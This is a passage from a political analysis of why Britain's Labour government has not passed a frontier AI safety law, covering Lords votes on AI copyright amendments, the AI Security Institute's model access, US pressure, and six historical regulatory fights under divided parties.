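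Her first amendments would have required AI companies to comply with British copyright law and reveal how they collected material. Later versions focused on making them disclose which copyrighted works they had used. Peers backed her five times.

| Date in 2025 | For Kidron's amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
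| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

The Commons rejected Kidron's proposals every time. MPs removed the 12 May amendment by 297 votes to 168 and the next one by 195 to 124. Against the 12 May amendment, ministers invoked financial privilege, the Commons' traditional control over public spending. By convention, the Lords don't insist on an amendment that the Commons has rejected on this ground, so Kidron had to keep redrafting hers.

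Peers gave way on 11 June, and the bill became law eight days later. They had got the government to commit to publishing an economic impact assessment and a report on AI developers' use of copyrighted work within nine months, with a progress statement within six. The Act did not require AI companies to disclose anything.

The Lords could have blocked the bill permanently, because the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords after a delay, don't apply to bills that begin in the Lords, such as this one. But peers are unelected and seldom want to defeat a government bill that MPs have repeatedly approved. Tsebelis's observation about coalition partners also applies to peers, since a chamber that won't risk a confrontation has no effective veto.

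Most of Kidron's supporters came from outside Labour, so the votes are better evidence of the second chamber's weakness than of Labour rebels' weakness. The 2023 revolt over the Online Safety Act, by contrast, came from the governing party's own MPs. Kidron's campaign may also have achieved more than the data Act suggests. Breese found in October 2026 that developers still needed a licence to train on other people's work in the UK, so ministers hadn't enacted their preferred exception. But the data bill never contained that exception, so the votes in the Lords can't have blocked it directly.

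### Did division delay the bill?

Labour's divisions explain little of the delay. There is no public sign that a Labour faction large enough to matter threatened to vote against a frontier bill, and ministers never introduced one for members to oppose. The decision in June 2025 to combine safety with copyright is a partial exception, because it meant ministers had to settle a bitter and largely separate dispute before introducing what had been a fairly narrow bill. Even then, ministers could have gone ahead with the safety provisions alone.

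Lack of parliamentary time is an even weaker explanation. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates rules for essential services and their suppliers, was already before Parliament in 2026. In June the government defeated a proposal to require a strategy on reliance on foreign technology by 255 votes to 77 (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). On 12 October Narayan told Parliament that ministers were considering how to strengthen the bill against AI cyberattacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Ministers tabled an amendment a week later.

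That amendment may become the UK's nearest equivalent to a frontier AI safety law. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argued that it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, with sanctions for those that refused. It could cover a developer whose model an energy company or data centre relied on. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described a narrower aim of helping the government understand AI-related cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring. Much depends on the detailed rules, which ministers planned to write after consulting industry. The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

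Smith complained, reasonably, that Parliament would have very little time to examine such wide powers. The short timetable also shows how quickly a British government can legislate when it wants to.

Pressure from Washington better explains why the UK has no frontier AI bill. Campaigners told TechRepublic that American resistance to strong rules was quietly shaping British policy. In February 2025, the UK had joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit declaration. Neither point proves that ministers dropped a bill to please Trump, who may only have strengthened the growth camp's existing doubts. But the timing is consistent with American pressure, since Kyle was still promising a law just before Trump returned to office.

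That pressure is strong largely because the government depends on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to submit new models to the AI Safety Institute for testing. But by May 2024 the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, as Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The Commons science committee wanted the next government to name companies that refused access and to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators lacked the powers they needed, according to WiredGov.

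Labour renamed the body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A minister told MPs that it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks (Parallel Parliament, 2025). It now has more than 100 technical specialists. Constantin reports that the institute found two OpenAI tools had broken its hardest hacking test in five hours. Narayan told Parliament in October that ministers had spent weeks negotiating with the developers and the US government to keep the institute's access to unreleased models, and that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

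Officials fear that creating a regulator could end the institute's early access, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Byrne's committee reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. A legal right to test would help with all of these, but only if developers stayed in the British market.

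It is hard to judge how likely they are to leave. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK has no frontier law, so its delays must have another cause. The EU figure is only four percentage points higher despite the AI Act, although the Commission gained its full enforcement powers over these models only in August 2026. Binding rules therefore seem to cause some delay, but perhaps not much. However, the figures cover releases to customers, and a developer could keep selling in Britain while refusing to show the institute its unreleased models.

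Reynolds's claim that no single country could pass such a law is too strong. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one, and Byrne argues that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. But a British government has less bargaining power than California, where many of the developers are based, or the EU, which is a much larger market. That is a reason to expect a more modest British law, perhaps one close to California's, which the largest developers already follow.

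### A majority without a motive

Tsebelis's model explains why Labour's majority made so little difference. On the earlier scale of AI rules, if existing law is at 1 and Labour's leaders wanted a law at 4 in 2024, they would have preferred anything between 1 and 7 to existing law and could have passed it. If fear of losing access later moved their ideal back to 1, they no longer preferred any new law to the existing one. The size of the majority affects only whether leaders can pass a law they want, and Labour's leaders no longer wanted this one.

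A smaller majority might have helped the safety camp. If Labour had held a majority of ten, six of its MPs could have threatened to defeat other government bills unless ministers introduced the AI bill in the manifesto. With a majority of about 170, ministers could ignore a group many times that size. But the rebels would have had to be willing to carry out their threat, and nothing suggests that Byrne or his colleagues would have voted down unrelated Labour bills over AI.

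Ministers' position could change quickly, because it depends largely on the AI Security Institute's access, which developers and the US government can withdraw. If the institute lost that access even without a law, ministers would lose their main argument against passing one, and they would still have the votes to do so.

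## Historical cases of regulation under split governing parties

Most disputes over AI law since 2023 are unresolved, so this section compares six older fights over regulation whose outcomes are known. Three produced laws: the British Ten Hours Act of 1847, the American Mann–Elkins Act of 1910 on railways, and the British Online Safety Act of 2023. The other three were American bills that stalled, on climate in 2010, immigration in 2013 and 2014, and privacy in 2022. Because the cases were deliberately chosen to include three successes and three failures, they can't show how often divided parties manage to regulate. They can only suggest which conditions go with each result.

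### The Ten Hours Act

Textile workers and their allies campaigned for almost 15 years for a law limiting women and young people to ten hours' work a day in the mills. Both sides expected the law to shorten men's hours too, because the mills could hardly run without women and young people. Sir Robert Peel's Conservative government opposed the limit, but the question divided both main parties. In 1844 the House of Commons rejected a 12-hour day by 186 votes to 183, then a ten-hour day by 188 to 181. Ministers withdrew their bill, brought in another and made clear that they would resign if they lost, and the 12-hour day survived.

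A ten-hour bill failed again in May 1846, by 203 to 193. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Peel argued that it would amount to "an income tax of 15 per cent" on adult labour and might push work into places the law could not reach. Within weeks, against the wishes of most of his party, he had repealed the Corn Laws, which taxed imported grain. The Conservatives split into Protectionists and free-trading Peelites, and Peel lost office. Lord John Russell then formed a government of Whigs, the forerunners of the Liberals.

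The Whigs disagreed about factory hours as well, so Russell left his ministers free to vote as they liked. One of them told the Commons in February 1847 that nobody should expect the government to take "one and the same course" (Hansard). The bill passed its final Commons vote on 3 May by 151 to 88. Russell voted for it, and his Chancellor of the Exchequer, Sir Charles Wood, voted against it. An opponent protested that Parliament should not make such a law while ministers disagreed about it (Hansard), and wanted the act to expire after three years.

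The Conservative split explains at most part of the result. The bill passed its second reading, its first main vote, by 195 to 87 in February 1847 (Hansard). Supporters had gained two votes since 1846, while opponents had lost 116. A newspaper count had found 51 Protectionists voting with Peel in 1846, and only four of them voted against the bill in 1847. If the other 47 had opposed it again, it would still have passed by 195 to 134. Their release from loyalty to Peel therefore explains at most about two-fifths of the fall in opposition. A trade slump may explain some of the rest, because many mills were already working short hours and the limit would have cost them little.

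John Fielden, a mill owner and member of Parliament, introduced the bill, and the Commons debated it on Wednesdays, when private members' bills had priority, so ministers did not have to find time for it. Russell lacked a majority and depended on the Peelites, according to Britain Express' *Russell Administration*, and Peel voted against the bill. But the cabinet had no common position, so neither side could treat the vote as a test of confidence, and the result could not easily bring the government down.

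Public pressure was strong and well organised. Campaigners held 21 meetings in textile towns, and petitions reached Parliament from "an immense number of places" (Hansard's *House Of Commons*). The Peel Web describes a movement that drew on Tories, Liberals, Anglicans and Quakers. But mill owners soon found loopholes in the act that judges were reluctant to close, and Parliament had to legislate again in 1850 and 1853 before the limit worked.

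### The Mann–Elkins Act

President William Howard Taft had campaigned in 1908 for a stronger railway law. Republicans held the House by 219 seats to 172 and the Senate by 60 to 32, according to ProQuest's *61st Congress*. Insurgent Republicans, mostly from the Midwest and West, thought their party's leaders were too close to the railways and wanted a stricter law than Taft did.

The insurgents first weakened the leaders' control of the agenda. Speaker Joseph Cannon appointed the House's committees and chaired its Rules Committee. In March 1910, about 40 insurgents joined the Democrats to remove him from the Rules Committee, according to Historion's textbook chapter *Politics, 1908-1912*. With full attendance and a united Democratic Party, 24 insurgents would have been enough.

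The House voted on Taft's bill two months later. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Pass Hid Bill*, a press report from the time, records that no Republican voted against it and 14 Democrats voted for it. It gives the result as 200 to 126, though other accounts give 201 votes in favor. By then, members had made the bill considerably stricter. A Democrat who voted against it complained that it had originally been drafted in the railways' interest, but conceded that every House amendment had improved it (Utah Digital Newspapers).

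The insurgents were weaker in the Senate, where ten insurgents and all 32 Democrats would together have had only 42 of the 92 votes. *The Taft Railway Law* (The Public, 1910) reports that on 31 May ten Republicans and 15 Democrats voted for a proposal from Robert La Follette of Wisconsin to value the railways' physical property, but lost by 30 to 25. Albert Cummins of Iowa had already lost by 35 to 29 on stricter terms for agreements between railways (*Victory for Leaders*, Utah Digital Newspapers).

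Even so, the leaders had to make a concession to secure the second of those victories. Morning Oregonian's *Railroad Bill in Danger of Wreck* (1910) reported that they had won over senators who disliked the whole section on railway agreements by promising to remove it. Taft had recommended letting railways arrange rate increases among themselves, but the final law did not allow it. Leaders could also play the two groups of critics against each other. On a single day in May, talk in the Senate moved from a deal with the Democrats over railway shares and bonds to one with the insurgents (Utah Digital Newspapers).

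Taft wanted a law and, according to the *Morning Oregonian*, planned to blame the insurgents if the bill failed. The Senate passed the bill 50 to 12 on 3 June, with only Democrats voting against it. *The Public* said the majority was so large because the leaders had accepted amendments from La Follette and his allies. Taft signed the act on 18 June. It let the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, suspend a new rate while judging whether it was reasonable, and made the railway prove that it was.

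The railways had helped their opponents by announcing rate increases while Congress was still debating. Large shippers organised against the increases, and the government went to court to stop 25 western railways from imposing them. Taft then persuaded the companies to withdraw them. Utah Digital Newspapers' *Inside History* repeats, without vouching for it, a Chicago Tribune story that the lawsuit's real purpose was to calm the public before insurgents and Democrats could pass something more radical. If the story was true, Taft was using executive action to limit how strict the law became.

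State law caused less trouble than it has in the dispute over AI preemption. States regulated journeys within their borders, and the federal commission regulated journeys between states. *The Mann-Elkins Act, Amending the Act to Regulate Commerce* (Dixon, 1910) lists a provision that required three federal judges, rather than one, to suspend a state law on constitutional grounds. This gave states some protection against railways that challenged their rules.

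### The Online Safety Act

Britain's Conservative government introduced the Online Safety Bill in March 2022 to make social media and search companies protect their users, especially children. Some Conservatives saw the bill's duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults as a threat to free speech, and ministers removed those duties in November 2022. Other Conservatives wanted a stricter bill.

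In January 2023 nearly 50 Conservative MPs, led by Miriam Cates and Sir Bill Cash, backed an amendment to allow prison sentences for managers whose companies failed to protect children. Labour supported it. The government's working majority was about 70, so roughly 36 rebels could have defeated the government if the whole opposition voted with them. Ministers conceded the day before the vote.

The government promised to introduce its own version in the House of Lords, under which managers who consented to or connived in serious breaches could be jailed for up to two years. The rebels' proposal extended the bill's existing liability for managers who withheld information from the regulator, Ofcom. The bill became law on 26 October 2023.

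Ministers controlled the timetable, but they wanted this bill and had put years of work into it. Public pressure was also strong. In September 2022 a coroner had found that online material contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed posts about suicide and self-harm. The rebels therefore made the law's penalties tougher, but they probably didn't decide whether Britain would have the law at all.

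### The climate bill

House Democrats passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions on 26 June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted no, many from districts that depended on coal, oil or heavy industry. The bill would have failed by 220 to 211 if the eight Republicans who voted yes had voted with their party.

President Barack Obama supported the bill, and Democrats controlled the Senate agenda. But Curry and Lee found that several Democratic senators were likely to oppose it, so its sponsors needed Republican votes to end debate. Lindsey Graham of South Carolina was the only Republican in the main negotiations. He withdrew in April 2010, partly because Democratic leaders were thinking of taking up immigration first. In July the majority leader, Harry Reid, gave up on holding a vote.

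The Deepwater Horizon disaster killed 11 workers in the same month that Graham withdrew. The oil spill kept fossil fuels in the news for months, but it also made it much harder to defend more offshore drilling, which supporters had hoped to allow in order to win votes. Voters were mainly worried about the recession and unemployment, and many feared that a cap would raise energy prices. That autumn, Joe Manchin, the Democratic governor of West Virginia, fired a rifle at a copy of the bill in an advertisement for his Senate campaign.

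The legislation failed more because of Democrats who preferred existing law to the new limits than because of preemption. The House bill would have suspended state emissions caps, including California's, from 2012 to 2017, but sponsors from states with strong climate policies accepted this in return for a national cap.

Obama's Environmental Protection Agency already had authority over greenhouse gases under a 2007 Supreme Court ruling. Supporters had hoped the prospect of federal regulations would make industry and reluctant senators prefer a law. The agency eventually issued emission limits for existing power plants in 2015, but the Supreme Court suspended them the following year.

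### The immigration bill

The US Senate passed an immigration bill on 27 June 2013 by 68 votes to 32. It would have given many unauthorised immigrants a path to citizenship, strengthened border enforcement and required employers to check whether workers could legally hold jobs. Fourteen Republicans joined all 54 members of the Democratic caucus, and President Obama was ready to sign it.

Republicans controlled the House. Many business groups and some party strategists wanted a deal, but most House Republicans opposed citizenship for people who had entered the country illegally. Speaker John Boehner refused to bring up the Senate bill or any other immigration measure that lacked the support of most of his party. Cox and McCubbins's theory of agenda control predicts this behaviour.

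Supporters believed that nearly all the Democrats and enough Republicans would pass the bill if it reached the floor, but it never got a vote, so this can't be checked. In March 2014, House Democrats filed a discharge petition on a similar bill and needed nearly 20 Republican signatures. They got none, even though three Republicans had co-sponsored that bill.

Polls found broad public support for a path to citizenship, but opponents had more influence in Republican primaries. In June 2014 Eric Cantor, the House majority leader, lost his primary to a challenger who accused him of favouring amnesty. Boehner had also said that his members didn't trust Obama to enforce a new law. A president's willingness to sign a bill can therefore lose it votes if the other party expects him to administer it badly.

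### The privacy bill

The American Data Privacy and Protection Act would have limited the personal data companies could collect and given people a right to see and delete it. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill on 20 July 2022 by 53 votes to 2. Both opponents, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were California Democrats.

They objected that the bill would override most of California's privacy law, part of which voters had approved in a 2020 ballot measure. The committee's amendments let California's privacy agency enforce the federal law, but the state legislature could not have passed stricter general rules. Governor Gavin Newsom and the agency also opposed this loss of power.

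Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a Californian, said on 1 September that the bill did not guarantee the same essential protections as her state's law, and House leaders never scheduled a vote. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for privacy, considered the bill's enforcement too weak. President Joe Biden favoured federal privacy legislation in general, so a veto was unlikely. Most Americans said in polls that they wanted more control over their data, but no single event made members of Congress fear the consequences of doing nothing.

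California had more than 40 Democrats in the House, enough to defeat a bill that only Democrats supported. This bill also had Republican support, and the committee vote suggests it could have passed without the California Democrats. But Pelosi would have had to rely on Republican votes to pass it over the objections of much of her own state's delegation.

### Which conditions separate laws from failures

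| Case | Key vote | Control of the agenda | Executive's position | Public pressure | Dispute over preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Hours Act, passed 1847 | Commons, 151–88 | Private member used time outside ministers' control | Prime minister in favour, cabinet divided | Strong and organised | None |
| Mann–Elkins Act, passed 1910 | Senate, 50–12 | Republican leaders, weakened in the House | Taft wanted a law | Strong, over rate increases | Minor |
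| Online Safety Act, passed 2023 | None on managers' liability; ministers conceded first | Ministers | In favour, but resisted the rebels' clause | Strong, over children's safety | None |
| Climate bill, stalled 2010 | House, 219–212 | Senate Democratic leaders | Obama in favour | Weak during the recession | Present, but not decisive |
| Immigration bill, stalled 2014 | Senate, 68–32 | House Republican leaders | Obama in favour | Broad support, intense Republican opposition | Minor |
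| Privacy bill, stalled 2022 | House committee, 53–2 | House Democratic leaders | Biden broadly in favour | Broad support, little urgency | Unresolved |

Access to the floor perfectly separates the bills that passed from those that failed, partly by definition, because a bill cannot pass without a final vote. Leaders also often withhold a vote because they expect to lose. The climate bill probably lacked 60 votes in the Senate, so a vote would not have saved it. Agenda control was more clearly a separate obstacle for the immigration and privacy bills, which may have had majorities in the House.

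Every government in the table either wanted a law or was prepared to accept one, yet half the bills failed, so a willing executive doesn't explain which ones passed. The six cases can't show that the executive is unimportant, because none had a hostile one. The earlier votes on factory hours are a better test. The ten-hour limit lost in 1844, when Peel's ministers threatened to resign over it, and again in 1846, when Peel opposed it. It passed when Russell supported it and let his colleagues vote freely. Other conditions had changed by then, but none of these votes suggests that dissenters can easily defeat a determined executive. None of the three successful laws faced a veto like the one Trump might use in 2027.

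Having a text already under consideration did not guarantee passage either, since all six bills had one. Whether the party's leaders wanted the bill mattered more. Taft and the British Conservative leaders wanted theirs, so dissenters in their parties could bargain over the contents. Most House Republicans in 2013 disliked the bill before them, and they lost nothing they valued by ignoring it.

Agreement on preemption seems to have been necessary for the privacy bill but irrelevant to several of the others. Two of the successful laws came from a national parliament with no state regulators to displace, and the railway law divided responsibility between state and federal authorities. The climate bill failed even though its sponsors had agreed on preemption.

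Whether the dissenters preferred the bill to existing law explains more. The insurgents of 1910 and the Conservative rebels of 2023 wanted a stricter law than their leaders did, but they preferred a modest one to none. The dissenters who stopped the three failed bills preferred existing law. Coal-state Democrats and House Republicans thought the new rules went too far, while Californians thought the privacy bill did too little to justify replacing their state's law. This pattern fits Tsebelis's theory, and most of the dissenters had made their preferences known before the final outcome. But it rests on six cases, and others might not fit.

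### How far each case resembles AI

Factory reformers demanded a ten-hour working day, which anyone could understand and an inspector could check with a clock. Ten hours meant the same thing in 1850 as in 1847, so Parliament could repair the act without rethinking its purpose. A frontier AI law has to describe dangerous capabilities that may change before the regulator has hired its staff. Mill workers also knew the harm at first hand, while the worst harms AI might cause have not yet happened. Finally, only a few companies develop frontier models, whereas the mill industry was large and scattered. One manufacturer told the Commons that the industry employed 650,000 people (Hansard).

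The opponents' arguments were much the same, though. Henry Labouchere, another minister who voted against the ten-hour bill, warned that American and German factories would go on working 12 hours a day. Supporters replied that earlier limits had not brought the ruin opponents predicted. That is a reason to be cautious about similar warnings over China, but they could still be right, because a lead in AI could matter far more than a lead in cotton.

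The railways of 1910 are a closer match to frontier AI in the number of firms, and suspending a rate pending review resembles holding back a model until it has been tested. But Congress was strengthening a regulator that had existed since 1887. Railways also published their rates, so shippers could calculate what an increase would cost them, which gave the insurgents rich and well-informed allies. And AI developers can release a model in another country first, or limit a government's access to it, while a railway couldn't move its tracks abroad.

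Cates and Cash's revolt resembles the populist campaign on chatbots more than the one for frontier safety. It concerned harm to children from services already in use, and the rebels needed only one additional clause. The British government published its plans for online safety in April 2019, and the main duties to protect children took effect in July 2025. Over a similar period, AI developers went from models that could barely write a coherent page to agents that do days of skilled work. A frontier law that took six years would probably take effect too late to cover the models legislators had in mind.

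Of the six cases, only climate policy resembles AI in involving both a severe long-term danger and the fear that foreign rivals would not restrain themselves. The main difference is that an AI law would directly affect far fewer businesses, which probably makes it easier to pass. An emissions cap would have affected thousands of power plants and factories, and potentially most household energy bills, so senators from many states had local industries to protect. AI testing and reporting duties would fall directly on a few developers, most of them in California. However, those developers can concentrate their lobbying on a president or a few committee members. They also know far more about their models than the government does, whereas officials could measure a power plant's emissions without relying on its owner.

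The immigration bill is the weakest comparison to AI legislation in substance, since it was mainly about people's legal status and only partly about duties on business. Members of Congress also had much more settled positions on immigration than they do on AI. The bill is useful as a procedural example because 14 Republican votes in one chamber did not force a vote in the other. However, sponsors of an AI bill in 2027 are more likely to face a veto than a refusal by chamber leaders to hold a vote.

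The privacy bill most resembles the FRONTIER Act because both came out of bipartisan House negotiations and offered federal duties in exchange for limits on state law. But privacy rules would have covered companies throughout the economy, not just a few large developers, so the cost of complying with 50 different laws was a stronger argument for preemption. Leaving stricter state AI rules in place would therefore cost businesses less than leaving state privacy laws in place would have in 2022, although Trahan's loss of Obernolte as a sponsor suggests that some Republicans would still oppose it.
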